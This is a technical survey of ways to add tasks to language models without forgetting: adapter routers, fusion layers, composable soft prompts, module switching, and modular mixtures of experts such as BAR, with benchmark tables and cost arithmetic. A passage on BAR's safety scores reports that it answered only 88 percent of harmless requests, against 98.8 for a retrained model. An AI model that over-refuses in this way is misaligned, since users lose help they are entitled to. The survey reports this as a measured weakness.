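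The most direct way to choose a module is to train a classifier on labeled examples of all the tasks. The classifier can also forget, so the developer has to keep examples of every old task and retrain it whenever a new task arrives. Mohta and colleagues mention methods that store about 50 examples per task for this purpose. Some of these methods also run the model twice for each request, once to choose a module and once to answer.

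Other routers store a prototype for each task, usually the average of the vectors that the frozen base computes for the task's examples. A new input goes to the module with the most similar prototype. Adding a task requires computing only one more average, and the old prototypes stay valid because the base never changes. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) allows several prototypes per task, because a task such as question answering can include both short factual questions and questions about long passages. *CaLLM* (2026) also uses prototypes during training, to decide whether new data should go to an existing adapter, a new one or a repurposed one. Repurposing can overwrite a rarely used adapter, although the paper reports that its router grouped similar tasks well enough to avoid this.

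Adding a task can change which module the router picks for an old task's inputs, even though the old prototypes remain valid. Suppose an old task has the prototype (1, 0) and one of its inputs is (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. If no other prototype is closer, the router picks the right module. The developer then adds a task with the prototype (0.6, 0.8). This prototype has a cosine of 0.96 with the input, so the router now picks the new task's module, which was never trained on the old task.

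### How often routers choose well

D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, tested routers on 48 language tasks, each with its own LoRA. Their router needs no training. At every layer, it passes the input through each adapter, compares the direction of the result with that adapter's prototype, and mixes the adapters that match best. They compared it with a retriever trained to match inputs to adapters. The table gives the average score over groups of tasks for Llama-2 models of two sizes.

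| Choice of adapter | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Always the task's own adapter | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| Trained retriever | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| Prototypes | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| Prototypes, with the task's own adapter removed | 47.7 | 54.5 |

Both routers scored 6 to 8 points lower than a perfect choice of adapter would. Removing the task's own adapter lowered the prototype router's score by only about 2.5 more points, so adapters trained on similar tasks accounted for much of its score.

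A task's own adapter isn't always the best one. On working out which noun a pronoun refers to, the smaller model scored 53.0 with the task's own adapter and 63.0 with the prototype router. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) test the available adapters on a small labeled set for each task, record the best one, and then match each input to a task rather than directly to an adapter. On the same 48 tasks, this reached 101.2 percent of the score of each task's own adapter. It did about as well when they replaced the 48 adapters with more than 1,500 public ones. The router needs no training, but the developer has to keep some labeled data for every task to find out whether a new adapter beats the old ones.

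### Routing for images and text

Mohta and colleagues add tasks without old data by training a routing vector v for each module. They first train a LoRA on the new task alone. Then they freeze it and train v for 100 steps on the same data, with the layer computing

W₀u + σ(v · u) · BAu

Here u is the layer's input for one token, and σ maps the score v · u into the range from 0 to 1. When the model is used, each layer compares all the modules' scores for each token and applies the module with the highest score. A single answer can therefore use several modules.

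They tested this on four tasks in sequence: writing captions, judging whether a picture supports a sentence, detecting hateful memes and naming a film's genre. The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter model. The caption score uses its own scale, and the last column gives the average score on three tests of general abilities.

| Training | GPU-hours | Data | Captions | Support | Memes | Genres | General |
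|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 0.795 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 46.6 | 74.4 |
| Sequential | 10.0 | 1× | 1.181 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Joint retraining | 28.7 | 4× | 1.340 | 83.6 | 73.9 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| Modules with routing vectors | 10.6 | 1× | 1.305 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 63.2 | 74.1 |

Routing took about as much compute as sequential training and preserved the general abilities. Joint retraining scored about 3 points higher than routing on two of the tasks, though the gap was about 1.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. Sequential training with replay took 13.5 GPU-hours and 2.2 times the data.

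The compute savings depend on the tasks arriving one at a time. The first task took 2.5 GPU-hours, so retraining on all the data after each of four arrivals should take about 2.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 25 GPU-hours, close to the reported 28.7. A developer who had all four datasets from the start could train on them jointly once, in about 10 GPU-hours.

Each routing vector is trained without the other vectors' data, so training does not ensure that the right module is chosen for each input. Routing still mostly worked in this experiment. The meme score was 71.6 when the meme module was added, and 71.2, 70.8 and 71.2 after each of three further modules. On a second benchmark, covering satellite images, medical images, art, science and finance, routing averaged 69.7, compared with 69.8 for always using the right module. Routing probably worked better here than on the 48 language tasks because these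 subjects look very different from one another.

The method also can't choose the base model alone, because one module always has the highest score, even for an input that fits none of them. Before the genre module existed, adding the meme module lowered the score on the genre task from 48.3 to 45.3, slightly below the base model's 46.6. All the modules also have to stay in memory.

### Mixing the outputs of several modules

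Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, combine adapters with a small attention layer instead of choosing one. They first train an adapter for each task. Then they freeze the base and all the adapters, and train only the new layer on the data of one target task. If h is the output of the base's feed-forward block and z_n the output of adapter n, the weight of that adapter is

w_n = exp(Qh · Kz_n) / the sum over all adapters m of exp(Qh · Kz_m)

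and the layer's output is the sum of w_n · V z_n. Training adjusts the matrices Q, K and V, so the layer learns which adapters help the target task, separately for each token and each layer of the model.

On 16 text classification tasks with a BERT model, separate adapters averaged 76.1 percent accuracy and fusion averaged 77.3. The gain came mostly from small datasets. On three datasets with fewer than 5,000 examples, accuracy rose from 71.0 to 76.8, from 85.2 to 90.3 and from 86.1 to 92.1. On the largest dataset it didn't change. The fusion layers for small tasks relied heavily on adapters from large, related tasks, which recovers some of the transfer between tasks that is lost when modules are trained separately.

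Each fusion layer serves only one target task, so the application or a router still has to identify the task. A new task needs its own layer, trained on its own data, and the old layers keep working without the new adapter. An old task can benefit from the new adapter only if the developer retrains that task's fusion layer on its original data. According to *I2I* (2023), each fusion layer adds 20 to 40 percent of the base model's parameters, so after five tasks the layers together have more parameters than the model. Computation grows in proportion to the number of adapters.

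*AdapterDistillation* (2023) avoids the extra layers and does not affect existing tasks. It uses a fusion layer only while training the new adapter, which learns to reproduce what the old adapters contribute, and then discards the layer. This lets the new task benefit from the old ones but does not improve them.

Ngai and colleagues removed the need for a task label by training one fusion layer on data from all their tasks. Its average word error rate matched that of adapters chosen by label and was 8 percent lower than that of a model fully fine-tuned on all the tasks. But this is joint retraining on a smaller scale, so adding a task requires the old tasks' data again. It also brings back the problem of dividing training among tasks. Recordings of call-center agents made up less than 1 percent of the training examples, and on these the fusion layer's error rate was more than 10 percent higher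 than that of adapters chosen by label.

### Combining modules in the input

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, combine modules by placing them one after another in the model's input, without a router or a mixing layer. Each module is a soft prompt of 256 vectors. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and four specialists that others had trained from it with reinforcement learning, in math, code, science and instruction following.

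For each specialist, they collected its answers to questions from its own domain and kept those that passed an automatic check. They then froze the starting model and trained the prompt for 200 updates to make the model reproduce these answers. Because a prompt trained alone might fail when other prompts precede it, they placed 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text in front of it in half the examples. With the same optimizer, this raised the average for the four combined prompts from 64.5 to 66.6.

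Without prompts, the model averaged 50.41 across a set of benchmarks, one per domain. With the instruction prompt it averaged 60.99, and adding the science, code and math prompts in turn raised the average to 61.67, 63.67 and 67.83. Joint distillation from all four specialists reached 67.79. The table compares the final combination with the alternatives.

| Model | Math | Code | Science | Instructions | Average |
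|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.9 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 50.4 |
| Each specialist on its own domain | 81.8 | 66.9 | 50.4 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Each prompt on its own domain | 80.9 | 64.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| All four prompts together | 80.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| TIES merge of the specialists | 81.3 | 65.4 | 57.1 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Joint distillation | 83.3 | 66.2 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 67.8 |

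Using all four prompts beat choosing the right one by 2.4 points, and almost all of the gain came from science. Most of that came from the math prompt, since removing it lowered the science score by 6.5 points. The merge and joint distillation also improved science, so this transfer isn't specific to prompts. The last three averages are too close to rank, especially as the math test has only 30 problems.

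The prompts also interfered with one another. Adding code lowered the instruction score from 66.71 to 64.58, and adding math then raised it to 68.42. Removing the math prompt from the full set raised the code score by 1.9 points but lowered the average by 4.2. Removing the instruction prompt lowered the instruction score by 12.9. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the prompts, the average hardly changed, at 67.7. In that order, removing either the science or the code prompt lowered the average by less than half a point, so each added little to what the other three provided.

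They also trained each new prompt with the earlier ones frozen, as in progressive prompts. This gave lower averages at every stage, ending at 65.2. The instruction score fell to 52.7 after the science prompt was added, although the instruction prompt itself hadn't changed. Unlike in the original version, every input here gets every prompt, so freezing the old prompts doesn't protect the scores on earlier tasks.

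On six benchmarks outside the four domains, the combined prompts averaged 56.6, compared with 54.1 for the merge, 53.5 for joint distillation and 50.3 for the starting model. Much of the lead came from calling tools correctly.

Prompts also slow the model very little when requests use different modules. Zhang and colleagues tested a 20-billion-parameter model with inputs of 20,480 tokens and 32 requests at a time, each with its own module. The model produced 721 tokens per second without modules, 715 with prompts and 299 with rank-4 LoRAs. A LoRA adds computation at every layer for every new token, while a prompt only makes the input a little longer. Merging a LoRA into the weights avoids the extra computation only if all the requests share that LoRA.

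Each request in that test used only one prompt. Four prompts would add 1,024 vectors to the input, which is 5 percent of a 20,480-token input but half of a 2,048-token one. A hundred prompts would take up 25,600 positions, so a large library would need a router. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts by hand and leave automatic selection to future work. They also tested composition on only one model with four domains.

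### Letting the model switch modules

*WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets a model switch between modules in the middle of a task. The researchers trained three LoRAs on a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each for planning research, searching for evidence and writing the answer. The model loads and releases a module with the same kind of call it uses for outside tools, and only one is active at a time. The training data for each module includes the call that hands back control, so the module learns when to stop. In the soft version the model decides which module to load, and in the hard version the software sets the order.

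Over eight research benchmarks, the hard version averaged 45.5 percent, the soft version 43.2, a fully fine-tuned model 42.8 and the best merge of the three LoRAs 35.7. Letting the model choose lowered the average score by about 2 points, although it helped on the most varied benchmark, where the soft version scored 46.6 and the hard one 40.8. After each switch, the model must reprocess the retained text with the new weights. Switching took 8.2 percent of the running time in the soft version and 2.8 percent in the hard one.

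In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the three stages in sequence and found that separate modules protect the tasks only if each module gets one task's data. A single shared LoRA with as many parameters as three separate ones later lost 49 percent of its gain on writing. Three separate LoRAs, each trained on a random mixture of the stages, lost 42 percent. Three LoRAs trained on one stage each lost none.

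To add a task, Shi and colleagues trained a fourth LoRA for computing with code on about 3,200 examples, and added its name and description to the list that the model reads. They did not retrain a router or replay old data. They required the digital fingerprints of the base model and the three old modules to be the same before and after the addition. With the new module, scores on three science and programming tests rose from 26.5 to 29.0, from 40.0 to 40.5 and from 14.0 to 16.0. These gains are only five, three and two more problems solved, so they are weak evidence that the module helps. The model solved one more of the 103 tasks in the old benchmark, so there was no sign of damage. It loaded the code module on 2 of 80 tasks that needed no computation.

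### Where interference returns

When the task is known and only one module is active, the output for an old input x is f(x; θ, φ₃), which later modules can't affect. With a router, the output is f(x; θ, φ_r(x)), where the choice r(x) depends on every module in the library. With combined prompts, it is f(x; θ, φ₁, …, φ_K). With either a router or combined prompts, adding a module can change the output for an old input even though no old parameter has changed, so tasks can still interfere through the choice or combination of modules.

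Shi and colleagues saw this in their own system when they tested general abilities with outside tools turned off but the modules available. The score on following precise instructions fell by more than 4 percent, even though the base model hadn't changed. Full fine-tuning lowered the same score by 19 percent. Their criteria for adding a module successfully therefore include stable scores on old tasks and few wrong choices, as well as unchanged parameters.

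This kind of interference is easier to undo than forgetting, because removing the new module restores the old behavior exactly, without any training. Detecting it still requires testing the old tasks after every addition, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 15 with four modules to 1,023 with ten. Interference can also weaken safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that their four prompts together made the model better at refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless ones, but they warn that a frozen base doesn't guarantee this for other prompts or combinations.

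## Modular experts compared with full retraining

Most of the experiments so far test only one or two methods, and they use different models, so their scores are hard to compare. Morrison and colleagues compared most of the methods by adding math, code, tool use and safety to a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model and testing every method on the same 19 benchmarks. Their own method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), gives each task its own module but doesn't keep the base completely frozen.

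### Two forerunners in pretraining

BAR builds on two methods for continuing a model's pretraining on several subjects separately. Both produce a mixture of experts, a network whose layers each contain several parallel feed-forward blocks (the experts) instead of one. For each token, a small router computes a score for every expert from the token's internal vector x. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights p_i that add up to 1. The output of the layer is

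the sum over the k chosen experts i of p_i · E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The experts share all the other layers, including attention and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens).

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) trained three copies of Llama-2-7B separately, on 201 billion tokens of math, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia. The copies forgot a lot, and the code copy's score on a trivia test fell from 58.5 to 29.9. The researchers combined the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original model into one mixture-of-experts model and averaged the remaining parameters. They then trained the whole model on 80 billion more tokens from all the subjects, with two experts active per token.

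The mixture averaged 47.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for the original model. A dense model (one with a single feed-forward block per layer) scored 44.5 after training on the same text. Separate training processed 533 billion tokens, while a mixture trained jointly from the start processed 252 billion on a slightly larger compute budget and scored 47.3.

This method is awkward for adding tasks because the developer has to repeat the final joint stage for each new expert, using the data of every task. *MixtureKit* (2025), a software framework for building such mixtures, makes a similar objection and offers an alternative, Branch-Train-Stitch, which keeps the experts intact and trains mainly small layers connecting them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that freezing the experts during the joint stage hardly changed the results, so this stage mostly trains the router and the averaged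 layers.

The router can also favor one task over another. Without a loss term that spreads tokens more evenly across the experts, it sent almost none to the code expert. Adding the term raised one programming score from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the grade-school math score from 34.6 to 29.8.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the joint stage so that organizations such as hospitals could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model and duplicates the feed-forward block in every layer. The owner trains one copy, the expert, on its own data and keeps the other frozen as an anchor, along with all the shared layers. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same anchor, the experts can be combined later without being trained together. Without this arrangement, the combined model's average fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

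Each owner also trains one row of the router's matrix, and combining the experts means stacking the rows. The rows were never trained against one another, and the routing vectors of Mohta and colleagues have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues therefore lower the new experts' scores slightly, so that the public expert is the default.

The model combining public, math, code and educational-text experts averaged 47.8 after light tuning of its router on public text. A mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same training compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Separate training therefore scored slightly higher with the same compute, but joint training scored higher when it had enough compute to process all the data.

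### Unfreezing the shared layers

BAR also pairs a frozen anchor with one new expert. The anchor holds the feed-forward blocks of the post-trained starting model. The new expert starts from the pretrained model's blocks, so that it doesn't inherit behavior learned in post-training. The developer therefore needs the pretrained checkpoint as well as the post-trained model.

The math and code experts had mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens, then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the other two had only supervised fine-tuning. Freezing all the shared layers, as Shi and colleagues did, worked during mid-training but failed in the later stages. Tool calls use special tokens that were new to the model, and the tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the embeddings and output layer frozen and 46.4 with both trainable. A score near 20 probably means no ability, since a merged model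 that was almost non-functional scored 19.7. Morrison and colleagues saw no rise in reward during reinforcement learning on math while all the shared layers were frozen.

BAR unfreezes the shared layers in stages. They all stay frozen in mid-training, the embeddings and output layer become trainable in supervised fine-tuning, and everything except the anchor becomes trainable in reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward blocks can store, while post-training also changes behavior that depends on attention.

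The soft prompts of Zhang and colleagues complicate this explanation. On frozen models, the prompts recovered at least 90 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 comparisons. A frozen model can therefore produce the behavior that reinforcement learning teaches, although these prompts were trained to copy a specialist that already had it. Learning that behavior by trial and error may still require changes to the shared layers.

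After training the four new experts, BAR combines them with the anchor in one mixture and averages the shared layers that have diverged. Only the math and code experts changed their attention layers, so an average over four models keeps about a quarter of each change. Even so, the combined model scored about as well on each task as that task's own expert.

| Task | Its own expert | Combined model |
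|---|---|---|
| Math | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Code | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 |

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes parameters only slightly, as Wang and colleagues found in their four-stage sequence. In the last step, BAR trains only the router, using 5 percent of the supervised data from all the tasks.

### BAR against the other routes

The table compares the methods in seven categories, and the overall score is the plain average of the seven. "Post-training only" means retraining one dense model on all the tasks without repeating mid-training, and "full retraining" repeats mid-training too.

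| Method | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 31.3 |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 49.1 |
| Full retraining | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 50.5 |
| Post-training only | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 | 28.6 | 31.3 | 47.8 |
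| Branch-Train-MiX | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 46.7 |
| Sequential training | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 45.3 |
| Merging, without mid-training | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 36.9 |
| Merging, with mid-training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 6.5 |

BAR's 1.3-point lead over the model retrained with post-training only comes almost entirely from math and code, the two tasks for which BAR's experts had mid-training and the retrained model didn't. The lead is therefore weak evidence on whether separate training is better than joint training. The sequentially trained model had no mid-training either.

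Full retraining is the better comparison, and it beats BAR by 1.4 points. Retraining is almost 10 points better at code and 4.5 points better at chat, BAR is 3.6 points better on safety, and the two are nearly equal in math. Morrison and colleagues attribute BAR's safety advantage to its isolated stages. In an ordinary pipeline, reinforcement learning on math and code comes after the safety data and can undo some of its effect. The safety gap is much smaller when retraining skips mid-training, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one pair of models.

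In this comparison, Branch-Train-MiX trained only the router after combining the experts, without the original method's long joint training stage. It scored highest in math, but its code score was 18 points below BAR's. Morrison and colleagues think that fully independent experts can get better at their own subjects but drift too far apart to combine well. The merging results agree with the earlier evidence that merging needs specialists that have stayed close to their starting point, since these specialists had moved away from theirs during mid-training.

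### Adding and replacing one expert

Morrison and colleagues also built the mixture one expert at a time, without changing the existing ones.

| Experts besides the anchor | Overall | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Math | 38.9 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Math, code | 42.3 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
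| Math, code, tool use | 46.5 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Among the added tasks, backward transfer is −1.7 for math, +1.8 for code and −0.2 for tool use, so the mean is almost zero. The math average combines a fall on competition problems, from 40.0 to 31.6 between the first expert and the last, with a rise on grade-school problems, from 75.8 to 80.8. The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper gives two competition scores for the math expert (40.0 and 36.8) and two for the finished mixture (31.6 and 33.4). The smallest difference between them is 3.4 points.

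Morrison and colleagues also replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The mixture's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the math expert raised the math score from 43.2 to 56.2, with little effect on the other categories.

Small differences between these models mean little. On one programming benchmark the two sets of scores for the finished mixture are 50.8 and 46.0, although its overall average differs by only about 0.3 between them. Ai2's *BAR* model card lists nine released models, including the separate experts, so other researchers can repeat the tests. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, where most of BAR's authors work.)

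### Did the old abilities survive?

Morrison and colleagues' description of BAR as adding tasks without degrading existing ones is roughly true of the tasks they added and of general knowledge and reasoning, but not of chat, where the score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Chat was the main old task, because the starting model's post-training consisted of chat and instruction data followed by reinforcement learning on precise instructions. The model's score on precise instructions fell from 77.8 to 66.0, and its win rate against a reference model's answers fell from 20.0 to 11.4. Sequential training ended with almost the same chat score as BAR, 38.8, and both kinds of retraining scored about 5 points higher than these two methods.

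Most of this loss happened before the experts were combined. When each expert was paired only with the anchor, the chat score was already between 38.1 and 42.5. The new experts had not received the starting model's reinforcement learning on instructions, and their only chat training came from general examples mixed into supervised fine-tuning.

The frozen anchor can't prevent such losses, because the other experts are still active on chat messages. If the router gives the anchor a weight of 0.6, the other experts share the remaining 0.4. The attention layers and embeddings that feed the anchor have also changed.

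Morrison and colleagues compared experts fine-tuned only on their own task with experts also trained on the general data used to fine-tune the starting model. Training on the general data was the main factor in preserving old abilities. The table gives scores after supervised fine-tuning.

| Expert | Own task, own data only | Own task, mixed data | Chat, own data only | Chat, mixed data | Overall, own data only | Overall, mixed data |
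|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 33.6 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 | 25.8 | 36.8 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 39.3 | 28.2 | 37.2 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 19.8 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.6 |

Without the general data, chat performance collapsed despite the anchor, and the math and tool-use models scored lower overall than the starting model. Training on the general data is replay, so the developer needs the old fine-tuning data to train each expert. Retraining the router also requires a small sample of data from every task.

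BAR's safety average also hides a drop in how many harmless requests it answers. One of the five benchmarks in the average tests whether a model answers harmless requests that resemble attempts to trick it. The starting model answered all of them, BAR answered 88.0 percent, and the model retrained using only post-training answered 98.8 percent. On the four benchmarks with harmful requests, BAR averaged 95.5 and the retrained model 91.4. BAR has the higher safety average because it refused more harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless ones. If answering harmless requests counted as much as refusing harmful ones, as in Qiu's balanced average, the retrained model would lead by about 95.1 to 91.7.

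### Five experts against one dense model

BAR's mixture is also much larger than the retrained models. Each extra expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters in Shi and colleagues' mixtures, which use a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. The five-expert BAR model therefore has about 25 billion parameters, against 7 billion for each retrained model. Some of its score may come from this extra capacity, as in the vision experiments of Standley and colleagues. Comparing BAR with a jointly trained mixture of the same size would separate the effect of capacity from that of modular training, but Morrison and colleagues compared it only with dense retrained models.

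A mixture of experts usually saves computation by activating only a few experts per token, but BAR's main results use all five. The table shows results with fewer active experts.

| Active experts | Overall | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 94.5 |
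| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Four active experts do nearly as well as five, but with three, the math and code scores fall by about two thirds. The router evidently doesn't send each math token mainly to the math expert, since one or two active experts would then be enough for math. The experts are therefore less separate in use than in training. Morrison and colleagues suggest splitting each expert into smaller ones, which would give the router finer choices.

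Shi and colleagues report that a model with three active experts takes 2.5 times the computation of a dense one. At that rate, five active experts would take about four times the dense model's computation. Their eight-expert model stopped improving on a general knowledge test once four experts were active. If four were also enough for larger BAR mixtures, the computation per token would stop growing as tasks are added, but the memory needed for the parameters would keep growing.

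### Smaller experts and other bases

Full-size experts soon make the combined model too large for an ordinary computer's memory. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes Danish Foundation Models, a project that has worked on this problem because it wants institutions with private data to train experts that people can run on their own ordinary computers.

In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced six of FlexOlmo's experts with low-rank versions. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the expert and the public model and kept only its r strongest directions. The result has the same form as a LoRA and needs no further training. With the best rank for each expert, the seven-expert model shrank from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18.

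They chose those ranks using the same benchmarks that produced the average, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. The benchmarks also included no dedicated math or programming tests. The math expert needed a rank of 2,048, the highest they considered useful, and still lost performance. These experts had only been pretrained, so the result may not hold for BAR's math and code experts, which were also trained with reinforcement learning. Experts needed higher ranks on reasoning-heavy benchmarks than on knowledge-heavy ones, so the right size for an expert depends on its task.

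Next time, Morrison and colleagues would like to start from a model that is already a mixture of experts instead of converting a dense one. In the talk *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, BAR co-author Min argues that ordinary mixtures are a poor starting point because a subset of their experts can't handle a subject alone. *EMO* (2026) addresses this in pretraining by making all the tokens of a document use the same small pool of experts, which then specialize by subject without predefined subjects. According to Ai2's release post, *EMO* (2026), 12.5 percent of the experts come close to the full model's performance on a given task. That result concerns pretraining, whereas BAR's shared layers caused trouble only in later stages.

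Zhang and colleagues point out that methods with a learned router must retrain it whenever an expert is added. Retraining BAR's router takes little compute but requires some data from every old task, whereas their method only adds one more soft prompt to the input. They didn't test BAR, and their four prompts came from reinforcement learning on one model, without new mid-training, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

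Like other modules, BAR's experts fit only the base they were trained with, so upgrading the anchor currently means retraining every expert.

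## What repeated updates cost

If every task keeps its 25,000 steps, adding a fifth task makes a joint retraining run only a quarter longer. The total number of training steps grows much faster when tasks keep arriving, because each new run trains all the earlier tasks again.

### Ten additions, one at a time

Suppose a developer adds K tasks one by one, and each task needs c steps. Retraining from the same starting checkpoint takes c steps after the first addition, 2c after the second and cK after the last, which adds up to

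c · K(K + 1)/2

Training one module per task on a frozen base takes cK steps in total. For ten tasks of 25,000 steps each, retraining takes 1,375,000 steps and modules take 250,000. Retraining takes (K + 1)/2 times as many steps, or 5.5 times as many after ten additions and 10.5 after twenty.

A developer can also give every update the same budget of B steps. The total is then BK steps, but each task gets only B/K steps in the last run. The table uses B = 100,000 and the earlier illustrative loss curve, which has an exponent of −0.3.

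| Tasks added | Retraining, 25,000 steps per task | Constant budget | Steps per task in its last run | Loss per task | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 25,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,375,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.32 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 5,250,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 1.62 | 500,000 |

These runs all restart from the same checkpoint. If each run instead continues from the previous model, the old tasks accumulate steps while the newest one gets few. With 25,000 steps per update, divided equally among all tasks so far, the first of ten tasks gets about 73,000 steps in total and the tenth gets 2,500. The equal-share rule in the 114-month web experiment had the same weakness.

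Retraining takes so many steps here because the developer retrains after every addition. Retraining only twice, after the fifth and tenth tasks, takes 375,000 steps instead of 1,375,000. Retraining once, after all ten tasks are ready, takes 250,000 steps, the same as modules, but the first task has to wait for the other nine.

Many updates refresh an old task instead of adding a new one. A refresh takes c steps with modules and cK with joint retraining. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes a fully modular factory system, with separate models for every product on every plant line. Each pairing needs a network that learns to predict the manufacturing process and a control policy trained with that network as its simulator, so ten products on three lines require 60 models. The system regularly scans all the models to find those that need retraining, and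 these requests come in bursts that strain its GPU supply.

When the number of tasks stays the same, total retraining time grows only linearly with the number of updates. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026), the definition of a concept changed twelve times. Full retraining took about 202 minutes in total, or roughly 17 per change, and replay took about 62 minutes, or roughly 5 per change.

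### The routes side by side

The next table gives the number of steps K additions take by each route, with the figure for ten tasks of 25,000 steps each in parentheses. Replay follows the proportions in Qiu's experiment, with either one replay step for every three new ones (m = 3) or a fixed b = c/3 steps per old task. For distillation, the table assumes combining the specialists takes d = c/10 steps per task.

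| Route | Training steps | Old data kept | Old models kept | Parameters added | Re-test after each addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | cK (250,000) | None | None | None | Every task |
| Joint retraining | cK(K + 1)/2 (1,375,000) | All | Starting checkpoint | None | Every task |
| Joint retraining, constant budget | BK (1,000,000) | All | Starting checkpoint | None | Every task |
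| Replay, shared budget | cK + c(K − 1)/m (325,000) | Prompts or examples from every task | Previous model, if it is the teacher | None | Every task |
| Replay, fixed share | cK + bK(K − 1)/2 (625,000) | Prompts or examples from every task | Previous model, if it is the teacher | None | Every task |
| Specialists, merged | cK (250,000) | None | Starting model and all specialists | None | Every task |
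| Specialists, distilled | cK + dK(K + 1)/2 (387,500) | Prompts from every task | Starting model and all specialists | None | Every task |
| Modules, task known | cK (250,000) | None | Base | 0.6 percent of the base per rank-16 LoRA | New task |
| Modules with a router | cK, plus any router training | None, or a sample from every task | Base | The same, plus the router | New task and the router's choices |
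| Modular experts (BAR) | cK, plus router training | General fine-tuning data and a sample from every task | Pretrained checkpoint, anchor and all experts | About 60 percent of the base per expert | Every task |

Sequential training and merging need as few training steps as per-task modules do, but sequential training makes the model forget earlier tasks, and merging works only if the specialist models stay close to their starting point.

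The value of c can also differ between routes. In Biderman and colleagues' experiment on raw code, LoRA needed about four times as much compute as full fine-tuning. At that rate, modules match retraining in total compute only at the seventh addition, when (K + 1)/2 reaches four.

Replay can require storing only a little old data. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the planners of self-driving cars, replay stores 512 samples from each group of data the model has finished training on, or 3,584 by the end. In the LoRA runs, replay increased the number of training examples processed by about 19 percent for two orderings of the groups and 24 percent for a third.

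### Storing and serving many modules

At two bytes per parameter, a rank-16 LoRA for Llama-2-7B takes up about 80 megabytes. Ten take up negligible space, but a thousand take up 80 gigabytes, six times as much as the base model. A server with that many has to keep most of them in main memory and load them into the GPU on demand, which delays the first word of an answer.

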